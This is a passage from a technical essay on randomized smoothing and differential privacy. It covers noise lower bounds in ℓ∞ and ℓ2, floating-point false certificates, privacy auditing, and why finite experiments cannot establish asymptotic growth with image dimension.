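It remains to check that the result is additive noise with a small mean. Every decision in the algorithm depends only on the current errors and fresh random draws, not on x. The final error therefore has the same distribution for every input, so the procedure is M(x) = x + z with dependent coordinates. With probability of order 1/d^10, the corrections fail to bring the errors down. Even then, the largest error is no bigger than the largest of about 10d Gaussian and Laplace draws, which is of order r√(d/ε)·log d, so failures add almost nothing to the mean.

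The mechanism is thus D_MR-robust with E‖z‖∞ = O(r√(d/ε)), and it attains the ℓ∞ bound up to a constant factor. This also resolves the zero-concentrated version of Steinke and Ullman's problem positively. For 2 < p < ∞, neither this algorithm nor the packing argument closes the gap in its current form.

### The constant, and a smaller improvement

The published parameters keep the proof short but do not minimize the noise. Summing the thresholds guarantees a noise level of roughly a million times r√(d/ε), whereas Gaussian noise on ImageNet needs 3.3 times r√(d/ε). The guaranteed level would fall below the Gaussian level only if √(ln d) exceeded about a million, which would require d to have hundreds of billions of digits. On ImageNet, d/(log d)^10 is also far below one, so the final stage of the proof is meaningless there.

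Better parameters and tighter accounting would reduce the constant. *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2025) derives the exact parameter with which Laplace noise satisfies the D_MR condition. But it lists the sparse vector technique, which includes AboveThreshold, among the mechanisms whose exact parameter is unknown.

A simpler distribution already improves slightly on Gaussian noise at ImageNet's size. Let the density be proportional to

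exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²) − λ‖z‖∞),

which is Gaussian noise with a penalty on its largest coordinate. An ℓ∞ shift of r changes the penalty by at most λr. The Gaussian part contributes its usual divergence, at most α·dr²/(2σ²), along with a Gaussian average of exp(−λ‖z‖∞) taken around a displaced centre. By Anderson's inequality, displacing the centre can't increase such an average, because the function is symmetric and its level sets are convex. The noise is therefore D_MR-robust with

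ε = dr²/(2σ²) + λr.

At ε = 0.53, allocating a tenth of ε to the penalty makes E‖z‖∞ about 6% smaller than the Gaussian's on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the largest reduction is below 1%. As d grows, the reduction can approach 29%, but the factor of √(log d) remains. So Gaussian noise isn't exactly optimal for ℓ∞ even at realistic sizes, though the proven improvement is too small to matter in practice.

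### Unbiased mechanisms and squared length

Nikolov and Tang study unbiased mechanisms, a wider class in which the noise may depend on the data but the expected output must equal the true average. They let the variance of the Gaussian noise differ by direction and choose the best covariance for the set of possible records. They prove that, under concentrated privacy, every unbiased mechanism has an error at least roughly as large as that of the best Gaussian mechanism, on every dataset.

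"Roughly" here means up to a factor of √(min{p, log(2d)}), where the ℓp norm measures the error, not the perturbation. This factor is constant for Euclidean error but √(log(2d)) for the largest error in any coordinate, so the theorem leaves the same logarithmic gap. For additive noise, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results above show that the gap can arise because the lower bound is too weak or because Gaussian noise is too large. The first happens when one step can move the input anywhere in a Euclidean ball, and the second when it can move the input anywhere in a cube. In the cube case, the noise from the correction algorithm is symmetric about zero, so that mechanism is also unbiased.

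Their proof uses the Hammersley–Chapman–Robins inequality, a classical limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. Applied to additive noise, it implies that if a permitted shift has length t, the noise along that direction has variance at least t²/(e^(2ε) − 1). The denominator comes from the Rényi divergence of order 2, which D_MR robustness limits to 2ε. Summing over d perpendicular directions for ℓ2 gives

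E‖z‖₂² ≥ dr²/(e^(2ε) − 1).

Gaussian noise has E‖z‖₂² = dr²/(2ε). This is 1.78 times the lower bound at ε = 0.53, and the ratio tends to 1 as ε falls. For ℓ∞, at the two image sizes, perpendicular directions with entries of ±1 give the same ratio, because the Gaussian value and the bound both grow by a factor of d. Gaussian noise therefore leaves no logarithmic gap in expected squared length under D_MR robustness in either norm.

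The inequality also limits how much a better ℓ∞ mechanism could reduce the noise, because the largest coordinate can't be smaller than the root-mean-square coordinate. For small ε, no mechanism can make the root-mean-square size of the largest coordinate more than 3.7 times smaller than the Gaussian's on CIFAR-10, or more than 4.6 times smaller on ImageNet.

### Gaps that closed from above and from below

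A logarithmic gap between an upper and a lower bound does not show which of the two is loose. Private continual counting is a recent example. The task is to publish a running total, such as the number of disease cases so far, after each of n time steps while protecting each individual event. The standard method, the binary tree mechanism, adds noise to the counts for blocks of time and combines the noisy counts. Its expected worst error grows like (log n)^(3/2) under (ε, δ) privacy with ε and δ fixed, while the best related lower bound grew like log n.

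Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, raised the lower bound to order (log n)^(3/2), which showed that the existing mechanism was already optimal, as Gaussian noise is for ℓ2. They also proved that the mechanism's (log n)² error is optimal under pure privacy, where the previous lower bound was log n. Their proof first reduces the problem, as in smoothing, to noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the input, and then shows that noise accumulates along the branches of a tree.

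Better mechanisms have closed other gaps, such as the one in Steinke and Ullman's problem. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) proves the conjectured upper bound in another open problem from the same website.

AI systems have begun to supply such proofs. The main privacy theorems in *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026) were first proved with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 and Claude 4.6 later helped find simpler proofs. The researchers simplified these further and used newer models to produce a version for the proof checker Lean. The remaining D_MR questions, about the constant for ℓ∞ and the rate for p between 2 and infinity, are similar.

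### If only some orders count

D_MR robustness limits the divergence at every order α, but a certificate uses only the order at which L_α/α is largest. That order is about 1.45 for vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 1.4 for 0.99 and 0.01. Privacy researchers call it truncated concentrated privacy when the divergence is limited only at orders up to some maximum. A maximum of 2 leaves both certificates unchanged.

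It does change the ℓ2 result. With orders up to 2, the rule for a single step becomes

ln(1/q) ≤ 2·ln(1/p) + 2ε.

Each step can now more than double ln(1/p), whereas under the full condition each step could increase √ln(1/p) by at most a fixed amount. The tails of the noise can therefore fall much faster. The packing argument still works, but it now shows only that E‖z‖∞ must grow at least on the order of r·log log d.

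For fixed ε, independent noise with density proportional to exp(−cosh(zᵢ/s)) in each coordinate achieves that rate. If a shift v moves no pixel by more than s/2, the Rényi divergence between the noise and its shifted copy is at most a constant times ‖v‖₂²/s² at orders up to 2. For small ε, a scale s of order r/√ε is therefore enough, and the largest of the d noise coordinates is of order s·log log d.

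For small ε, the largest coordinate of this noise is about 14% smaller than the Gaussian's on CIFAR-10 and 20% smaller on ImageNet, while the standard deviation per pixel is only about 2% larger. Bounded noise is still excluded. So D_MR robustness, as Zheng and colleagues define it, does require the factor of √(log d) for ℓ2, but this requirement comes from high orders that these certificates never use.

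## Why experiments cannot establish a bound over all mechanisms

Zheng and colleagues called their lower bounds "not verifiable by experiments" because they weren't sure that any mechanism reaches them. They were right that experiments can't verify the bounds, but the reason is different. A mechanism that adds exactly as much noise as a bound requires would show that the bound can't be raised. It would not rule out another mechanism that adds even less noise, so it would be no evidence that the bound is true.

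The paper's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds are both true, even though some mechanism attains the ℓ∞ bound up to a constant factor and none attains the ℓ2 bound. In both cases, the only reason to believe the bound is a proof. Experiments on robust mechanisms wouldn't have revealed the mistake in the original proof, because the statements it was meant to establish are correct.

### One mechanism at a time

An experiment tests a particular mechanism, and there are infinitely many others. Even if every mechanism tested respects the bound, an untested one might violate it. A single robust mechanism with less noise than the bound requires would refute it, but to identify one we need to know both how large its noise is and how robust it is. We can easily measure the size of the noise by drawing it many times and averaging ‖z‖∞. Establishing robustness normally requires a calculation from the noise density, so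 a refutation would normally need a proof as well as an experiment.

In very low dimensions, a computer can calculate a lower bound that holds for all additive mechanisms. Rounding the noise to a fine grid is post-processing, so it can't increase the total variation distance for shifts by whole grid steps. The expected squared length is linear in the probabilities of the grid cells, and the limit on total variation can be written as linear constraints, so finding the least noise is a linear program. The solution of its dual proves a lower bound for every distribution on the grid. With small corrections for rounding and for noise outside the grid, the bound extends to all additive noise. But a grid with 100 cells per coordinate has a million cells in three dimensions and 10^6144 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

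### Bounds without a constant

No finite set of measurements can contradict a lower bound of Ω(r/√ε), because the bound allows any positive constant. If someone measures E‖z‖∞ for several robust mechanisms in different dimensions and divides each result by r/√ε, all the measurements are consistent with a lower bound of c·r/√ε, where c is the smallest ratio. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes asymptotic behaviour "rather than the exact values of the robust radii".

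A bound with an explicit constant can be refuted by a counterexample. With Blum and colleagues' constant of 1/800, the counterexample's noise would need to have less than 1% of the Gaussian's expected squared length at the same total variation distance. With the sharper constant of 1/12, noise with half the Gaussian's expected squared length would refute the bound when δ is small. Both constants are proved, so if someone reported such a mechanism, the first things to check would be the robustness calculation and the code.

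### Certified radius and attacked radius

The bounds also assume the worst possible base classifier, which for Gaussian noise is linear. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that the certificate gives the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary. A trained network's boundary is curved and may be much farther from the input than the certified distance.

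Cohen and colleagues estimated how far the decision boundary lies beyond the certified radius R by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using gradients to search for perturbations. Among images with a certified radius, the attack changed the label for 17% within 1.5R and 53% within 2R. So for about half of these images, no valid certified radius could exceed 2R. For the other half, the boundary may be farther away, or the attack may have missed a perturbation within 2R.

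Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, report a much larger gap. They ran three black-box attacks, which use only the labels the classifier returns, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The perturbations they found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. One of the classifiers, a network trained on noisy images and smoothed with σ = 0.25, was much like the one that Cohen and colleagues attacked. Cohen and colleagues used gradients and found perturbations within 2R for half the images, so much of the factor of 30 probably reflects the weakness of black-box search.

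Some settings in these experiments also affected the certified radius and the attacked distance in opposite ways. Certifying a large radius takes many noisy copies of each image, but the attacks had more difficulty when the classifier used few, because the label near the boundary then varies between queries and disrupts the binary search that all three attacks use. Raising σ allowed larger certificates but increased the attacked distance only slightly. Judging the required noise by attacked distance would therefore suggest that a small σ is enough, which may be true against these attacks but isn't guaranteed against others.

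A low certified radius can also reflect a loose proof, as the four radii calculated earlier for one Gaussian-smoothed classifier show. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the gap between certified and empirical robustness to the confidence intervals for the vote shares. With 1,000 labels, the usual correction divides the permitted error probability among 1,000 intervals. They group the unlikely labels together so that they need far fewer intervals. This enlarges the certified radii but doesn't explain the whole gap, so they also use a limit on how fast the network's output can change. A bound for every base classifier can't include such a limit, because it requires extra information about the network.

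Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are also directly comparable only if they use the same norm and count the same inputs. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy in every test, in one case by 30 percentage points. But the attacks have an ℓ∞ budget, while the certificates use an ℓ2 radius with the same numerical value. The accuracy under attack also counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The paper therefore treats the comparison as a consistency check.

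An experimenter can construct the worst case without training a network. For noise with a known density, it is a region where the ratio of the original density to the shifted one exceeds some threshold.

### What a finite sample can certify

Even if a network gave label A to every possible noisy copy, sampling could not prove it. When all n copies receive label A, the lower confidence bound on p_A is η^(1/n), where η is the permitted error probability. Cohen and colleagues substitute this into their formula to get the largest radius that n samples can certify, σΦ⁻¹(η^(1/n)). For η = 0.001, this gives:

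| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of the input. The number of copies therefore limits the radius that can be certified, which is why plots of certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero at some radius. This limit depends on the number of copies n and the allowed failure probability η but not on the dimension, so the position of the drop provides no evidence about the noise lower bounds.

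At moderate vote shares, limited sampling reduces the certified radius much less. If 90% of the copies receive label A, the radius is 1.28σ with unlimited copies, 1.27σ with 100,000, and about 0.9σ with 200. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives a general approximation for this loss from the central limit theorem. Two experiments with different sample sizes can therefore produce different radii for the same classifier and noise.

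Computing time limits how many images anyone can test. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies of each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose certificates that can check an image with a single run of the network, but these limit only the average rate of false approvals over future images, which is a weaker guarantee than one for each image.

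Also, the theorem's certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, while the classifier people use votes over a sample of it. Maho and colleagues point out that the sampled vote is random, so near the boundary the same image can receive different labels on different runs. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and an adversary can sometimes force it to abstain with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

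### False certificates that experiments exposed

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that this difference can invalidate a certificate. Their simplest example uses a one-pixel input and a base classifier that subtracts 210/255 from it, adds 210/255 back, and checks whether the result is unchanged. Because of rounding, the noisy value retains information about the original pixel value. With σ = 0.5, almost all noisy copies of 210/255 pass the check, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. From 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the label changes at 0, only 0.82 away.

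All the certificates rely on overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of nearby images, and Gaussian noise as computers usually add it can leave almost none. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value within 2/255 such that at least 1% of the noisy copies of the first could not have come from the second. If half the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image are changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total variation distance between the two computed distributions is therefore almost 1. Their Rényi divergence is infinite, so the noise isn't D_MR-robust for any ε.

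Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that receives false certificates of radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, all of which have an adversarial example within distance 1. To fix this, they round noisy pixels to a fixed grid and draw the rounded values directly, using random integers. This takes almost no extra time if the same noise is reused for every image. On ordinary networks, certified accuracies under the original and corrected procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein note that "a lack of a counterexample is not a proof of the correctness".

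*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also uses floating-point errors to attack certified classifiers, but it does not compare its success rate on smoothed classifiers with the failure rate that the certificates allow. The comparison matters because a certificate with an error probability of 0.001 may be wrong once in a thousand runs, so one violation is compatible with a valid method. Refuting the method requires more failures than the stated rate allows, such as a false certificate that recurs whenever the procedure is repeated, as in the one-pixel example.

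Other false certificates come from applying the theorem where its assumptions fail. Khilji and colleagues examined classifiers that discard noisy copies on which the network isn't confident. If such a filter discards nine copies out of ten and label A gets 90% of the rest, A's probability under the noise is 0.09. The theorem applies to 0.09, but someone might put 0.9 into the formula instead. In their one-dimensional example, this mistake gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at 0.10. For a publicly released classifier that uses a filter, they also found verified label changes inside radii computed this way.

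### Testing an unknown mechanism

If we don't know the noise density, we have to infer a mechanism's robustness from its outputs. Differential privacy researchers have studied this problem because companies often keep their privacy software secret. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) consider tests that usually accept private mechanisms and usually reject those that are far from private. They prove that no such test for pure differential privacy works with a finite number of samples.

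The proof compares two mechanisms that differ only in how often they give one rare output. On the first input, both give it with probability e^(−A−ε). On the second input, the private mechanism gives it with probability e^(−A), and the other mechanism with probability e^(−2A). The output's probability therefore changes between inputs by a factor of e^ε for the private mechanism and e^(A−ε) for the other. Telling the two mechanisms apart takes on the order of e^A/A samples, and A can be as large as we like.

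They remark that many of these results extend to Rényi and concentrated privacy. A similar example works for D_MR robustness. Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise, except that once in 10¹² draws it adds none. It then returns a given image unchanged with positive probability when that image is the input, and with probability zero for any other input, so the Rényi divergence is infinite. The chance of seeing a noiseless draw in 100,000 draws is one in ten million. No realistic experiment could distinguish this mechanism from Gaussian noise, and no vote share changes by more than 10⁻¹².

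(ε, δ) privacy can be tested with a finite number of samples, because very rare events hardly affect it. But without further assumptions, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A CIFAR-10 image with 256 levels per coordinate has about 10^7398 possible values.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simple histogram can estimate the pure or Rényi privacy parameter if the output lies in a closed interval and its density changes at a limited rate. It also proves that without such assumptions, no algorithm can estimate either parameter, however low the required precision and confidence. Anyone using the estimator must also trust the assumption about the density, because if the density changes faster than claimed, the estimator may confirm a false privacy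 guarantee.

Researchers instead look for violations, a practice they call auditing. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that returns a lower bound on a privacy parameter with a stated confidence. If that bound exceeds the claimed value, the claim is false at that level of confidence. The audit's bound is a lower bound on how much one mechanism reveals, not on the noise of all mechanisms.

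D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) audited PrivDPR, a published method for releasing network data while hiding any one member, in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*. They chose pairs of networks that differ in one member and ran the mechanism many times on each. From the first set of outputs, they selected an event whose probability seemed to differ between the two networks. They then drew new outputs to put confidence limits on its probability under each network, since reusing the first set would have exaggerated the result. The resulting lower bounds on ε exceeded the claimed value, which refutes the guarantee for the released code.

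Whether the auditors detected the violation depended on which statistic of the released network they used. An audit that finds no violation therefore shows only that the chosen inputs and statistics did not reveal one. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), the standard method approaches the true privacy parameter for some pair of inputs as the number of runs grows, but the auditor has to find that pair. No audit can be certain to find every violation, since the violating event may be too rare to appear. Confirming a guarantee requires a proof about the mechanism or its code. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) distinguishes formal verification, which can prove or disprove privacy, from statistical methods, which are used to look for refutations.

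### Using the proofs to design experiments

An image-smoothing mechanism is easier to audit when a lower-bound proof shows what to test. For example, if someone claims a larger ℓ∞ radius than independent noise allows, an auditor can follow the proof of Kumar and colleagues by shifting every pixel by the same amount and checking how the distribution of the pixels' sum changes.

Auditors can also fix ε and put a lower bound on δ, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes. With ε = 0, this is a lower bound on the total variation distance. If a supplier claims a distance of 0.1 but uses Gaussian noise with half the necessary σ, the true distance is about 0.2. Noisy copies of the two images then fall in the half-space bounded midway between them with probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. With 500 noisy copies of each image, an auditor can estimate the difference between these probabilities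 with a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to refute the claim.

Simulation can also measure constants that the proofs bound only loosely, such as the very large constant of the correction algorithm that attains the ℓ∞ bound. We could choose less conservative parameters, prove the robustness by adding up the divergences, and measure E‖z‖∞ by running the algorithm without any images. This would estimate an achievable constant and might show whether the algorithm can ever beat Gaussian noise at the size of real images.

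Comparing specific mechanisms does require trained networks. A fair test of cos² against Gaussian noise should train each network on the noise it is smoothed with, use the worst-case set for both certificates, and compare certified accuracy at the same radius. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If each mechanism were tested on a separate sample, the accuracies would have to differ by about six points to show a clear advantage, so both mechanisms should be tested on the same images.

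## How to test a claim about growth with dimension

The claim that Gaussian noise exceeds a bound by a factor of order √(log d) is about what happens as the dimension d grows without limit. The best-known smoothing experiments use two values of d, those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the experiments on these datasets also differ in their classes, photographs and networks. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they time an algorithm on inputs of limited size to learn how its running time grows. Their experience shows which claims about growth a few measurements can support.

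### What a finite set of sizes can show

McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues (2001), in *Searching for Big-Oh in the Data*, studied how to infer an algorithm's asymptotic performance from experiments. They point out that for any finite list of input sizes, some functions look constant at every size on the list but grow arbitrarily fast beyond it, so no method of data analysis can be right for all data. Sanders and Fleischer, in *Asymptotic Complexity from Experiments?*, agree that experiments cannot yield asymptotic formulas, but argue that combining experiments with theory can come close.

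As with the lower bounds, measurements can't refute an asymptotic claim that leaves its constant open. McGeoch and colleagues recommend testing a stronger claim that specifies the constant, such as that a sorting algorithm needs at most 3n log n comparisons. The constant must also be small enough that measurements could refute the claim. They call it cowardly to fall back on a bound of 100,000·n log n, which would be hard to refute even if the true count contained a small term in n log² n.

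In their most successful examples, the formula came from an incomplete theoretical argument and not from the data. In one example, only one of n processors has work at first, and at each step every idle processor requests work from another. By assuming, falsely, that the processors' states are independent, they derived an upper estimate of log n + log ln n + 1 steps until all are busy, with log to base 2. They then checked the estimate by simulating the process 1,000 times at each of 16 sizes, from 2 to 65,536 processors. In another example, a simulation of jobs assigned to processors suggested that the excess load on the busiest processor hardly depends on the number of jobs, and other researchers later proved this.

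Fitting a curve without such a theory worked less well. McGeoch and colleagues tested five rules for finding growth rates, and variants of them, on functions whose growth they knew. One test used noise-free data for the sorting algorithm Quicksort, with between 10 and 1,000 items, where the true growth is n log n. Five of the six procedures gave a power of n between 1.18 and 1.24, and one of those five gave n^1.2 as a lower bound, which is false. They report that none of the rules could distinguish logarithms from small powers.

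A constant term can hide growth. For the function 3x^0.8 + 10,000, a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes gave an exponent of 0.004 when x went up to 128. Doubling the largest x raised the estimate only to 0.006. A variant of the fit recovered 0.8 by first taking differences between successive values, which removes the constant. Random noise caused further errors, especially for slow growth. When the noise was about as large as the data, two runs of the same experiment gave exponents of 0.97 and 0.63 for a function whose true exponent was 0.2.

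The researchers dropped two more obvious methods after they failed early. In one, they transformed either the sizes or the measurements until the points lay on a straight line. The same data could appear to grow faster than x^2.2 or more slowly than x^1.8, depending on which they transformed.

### How little √(log d) changes

Between d = 3,072 and d = 150,528, √(ln d) rises by 21.8% and d^0.05 by 21.5%. To distinguish these growth rates from two measurements, we would need to know the ratio between the measurements to about a tenth of a percent. For comparison, certified accuracy measured on 500 images has a standard error of about two percentage points.

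Adding a dataset between the two would help very little. A power of d chosen to agree with √(ln d) at both ends differs from it by at most 1% in between. The difference is largest near d = 19,000, or images of about 79 by 79 pixels. Using larger images is no easier, because doubling √(ln d) means raising d to the fourth power. Starting from CIFAR-10, that takes d to about 9 × 10¹³, which is a square colour image more than five million pixels wide.

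Two data points can't rule out fast growth if the formula may include a constant term. The function 0.964 + 0.00066·√d rises by about 22% between the two image sizes, as √(ln d) does. But at d = 10⁹, it would be about 22 times its CIFAR-10 value, while √(ln d) would be 1.6 times its CIFAR-10 value.

We don't need images to test a claim about the noise itself. The median of the largest absolute value among the d coordinates of Gaussian noise is the value m for which all d independent coordinates have absolute value below m with probability one half. A computer can find m for any d. The table compares m with two formulas. Both match it at the dimension of CIFAR-10, and the power of d also matches it at the dimension of ImageNet.

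| Dimension d | True median, in multiples of σ | Multiple of √(ln d) | Multiple of d^0.0557 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.98 | 2.68 |
| 3,072 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| 150,528 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| 10⁶ | 4.96 | 4.84 | 5.09 |
| 10⁹ | 6.17 | 5.93 | 7.48 |
| 10¹² | 7.18 | 6.84 | 11.0 |

Someone who had only the two image sizes would prefer the power law, which is the wrong formula. The true median rises by 24% between those sizes. The power law fits this exactly, while √(ln d) predicts a rise of 22% and comes out 2% too low. At d = 10¹², however, the power law is 53% too high and √(ln d) is still within 5%.

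The remaining error comes from a smaller term that √(ln d) leaves out. The theory of extreme values gives a better approximation:

m ≈ t − (ln ln(2d) + 1.80)/(2t), where t = √(2 ln(2d)).

This is within 1.5% of the true median at every dimension in the table, although it has no fitted constants. As in the example of the idle processors, the formula comes from the theory, and the numbers serve only as a check.

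A claim about the shape of a curve can also give a bound on growth beyond the data. McGeoch and colleagues apply this to Shellsort, a sorting method whose average number of operations is not known for every variant. They propose that a certain function of the measured number of operations is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Further measurements could refute this, but if it is true, the existing data imply a bound close to n log n. For Gaussian noise, we might propose that ln m is a concave function of ln d. Its slope between d = 10⁹ and d = 10¹² is 0.022, so if the proposal is right, the largest coordinate grows no faster than d^0.022 beyond d = 10¹².

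*Using Finite Experiments to Study Asymptotic Performance* (2002), a later version of the same work, accepts that we may have to rely on well-tested hypotheses until someone finds proofs. Proofs are often available for the noise distributions considered here, so numerical results are mainly useful for finding constants and catching mistakes.

### What went wrong with fitted scaling laws

Machine learning researchers now routinely fit growth formulas called scaling laws, which predict how a network's error falls as the network or its training set grows. The formula is usually a power of the size plus a constant. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found differences in formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting method that may lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers also omitted details needed to repeat the work. *Scaling Laws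 for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 127 replications to measure how much a fitted exponent varies across implementations of nominally the same protocol.

An exponent fitted to only a few sizes can be unstable. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) fits a power law relating the best value of one setting to network depth. With one training run at each of four depths, the exponent was 0.73 ± 0.15 and the power law accounted for 95% of the variation. With three runs at each of six depths, on a harder task, the exponent was 0.10 ± 0.14 and a constant fitted better than the power law. *Phase Space Attention* attributes the difference to insufficient training on the harder task, among other causes, and keeps the first law. That may be right, but then the exponent describes networks trained to capacity and can't be assumed to hold for other networks.

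Comparing a formula with an alternative is useful only if the alternative is plausible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted exponential curves and power laws to a model's error as the training data increased, and the squared error of the fit was 50 to 100 times as large for the exponentials. This is good evidence against an exponential curve. For noise in smoothing, however, the plausible alternatives to a small power of the dimension are a logarithm and a constant, and fitting better than an exponential wouldn't exclude either.

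Zhao warns that an error in the fitted constant can distort the exponent, as in the example of 3x^0.8 + 10,000. He recommends fitting the formula to smaller runs, predicting a larger one and looking for a pattern in the errors. In the table above, this test would expose the power law only if the larger run had a dimension of many millions. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most existing methods produce a single best curve. The simplest formulas also can't describe curves that start flat or change direction, so a narrow error bar around a fitted exponent may leave out the main source of doubt, the choice of formula.

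### Experiments that change the size of the same images

An experimenter can isolate the effect of dimension by resizing a set of images and keeping the classes the same. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, and trained a 110-layer network at each size. They raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and scaled the perturbations used in training the same way. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar, which the researchers took as support for their result that the radius should be proportional to σ/√d.

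Much of this agreement follows from the formula. Each ℓ∞ radius is the Gaussian ℓ2 radius divided by √d, so for given vote shares it is proportional to σ/√d. The sampling limit, where the curves drop to zero, is also proportional to σ/√d and so falls at the same ℓ∞ radius in all three. The experiment did find that the vote shares stayed about the same when σ doubled and the image had four times as many pixels. This shows how well a network tolerates noise in enlarged images. But the experiment used only Gaussian noise, so it doesn't test the lower bound, which concerns every noise distribution.

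Kumar and colleagues instead shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels. They added noise to the small image and repeated each noisy pixel to restore the original size, so that every network had the same number of parameters. They trained a separate network for each resolution and certified 500 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

At σ = 0.12, the certified radius of the median image rose with resolution, even for perturbation norms with p above 2. For these norms, the radius falls with d at fixed vote shares, so the vote shares must have risen enough to compensate. For ℓ∞, going from 8 to 32 pixels a side divides the radius by four if the vote shares stay the same. A rise in the leading label's share from 80% to 99.96% would just offset this.

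Shrinking a photograph to 8 by 8 pixels removes details that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the larger images in this experiment contain more information as well as more pixels. The experiment also has few usable points, because at σ = 0.25 the networks couldn't certify the median image at 8 by 8 pixels, and at σ = 0.5 they failed at 16 by 16 too. Kumar and colleagues call the setup artificial, since people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the extra detail. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, they found no substantial rise in the ℓ2 radius, and the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d.

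### An experiment that changes only the shape of the noise

Kumar and colleagues also varied the shape of the noise while keeping the image size and the standard deviation fixed. They used generalized Gaussian noise, whose exponent q controls the tails, and trained a new network for each shape. For the image with median robustness, the share of votes for the leading label hardly changed from one shape to another.

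This result suggests that σ, the noise's standard deviation per pixel, is a better guide to accuracy than E‖z‖∞, the expected size of its largest coordinate, at least for this network and dataset. As q rises from 2 towards infinity, the noise changes from Gaussian to uniform, and on CIFAR-10 E‖z‖∞ falls from 3.7σ to 1.7σ. If accuracy depended mainly on the largest coordinate, the network should have classified noisy images much more accurately at larger q for the same σ, but it didn't.

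The result also makes it less likely that bounded noise, such as cos² noise, would improve accuracy by removing rare extreme pixels. Cos² noise is not in the generalized Gaussian family, but its tails are shorter than those of Gaussian noise and longer than those of uniform noise. Small differences in vote share could still matter when the vote is nearly unanimous.

### When the extra pixels are redundant

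The ℓ∞ lower bounds require the noise per pixel to grow like √d. Blum and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the noise will eventually obscure the useful information in an image. Cohen and colleagues had already argued for a limit on this conclusion. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize in the larger version but not in the smaller one, because the eye can average over neighbouring pixels.

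A simple construction makes the argument exact. It starts with a small image of d pixel values and a smoothed classifier that uses noise of standard deviation σ. Replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels gives 4d values, and each value receives independent noise of standard deviation 2σ. The new base classifier averages each block and passes the result to the old base classifier.

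The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation 2σ/√4 = σ. The old classifier therefore receives the same distribution of noisy images, and every vote share is unchanged. Since the standard deviation of the added noise has doubled, the certified ℓ2 radius doubles. To get the ℓ∞ radius, we divide the ℓ2 radius by √(4d) instead of √d, which cancels the doubling.

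The true ℓ∞ robustness is also unchanged. An adversary who may change each pixel by at most r can change each block's average by at most r, and can reach that limit by changing all four pixels equally. The averages can therefore change in the same ways as the pixels of the small image.

Larger blocks work the same way. Blocks of 7 by 7 pixels enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224, the size used for ImageNet, and σ must then be seven times as large. The table starts from a CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with σ = 0.25. The radii are for vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

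| | 32 by 32 | 64 by 64 | 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per pixel, σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Certified ℓ2 radius | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.24 |
| Certified ℓ∞ radius | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
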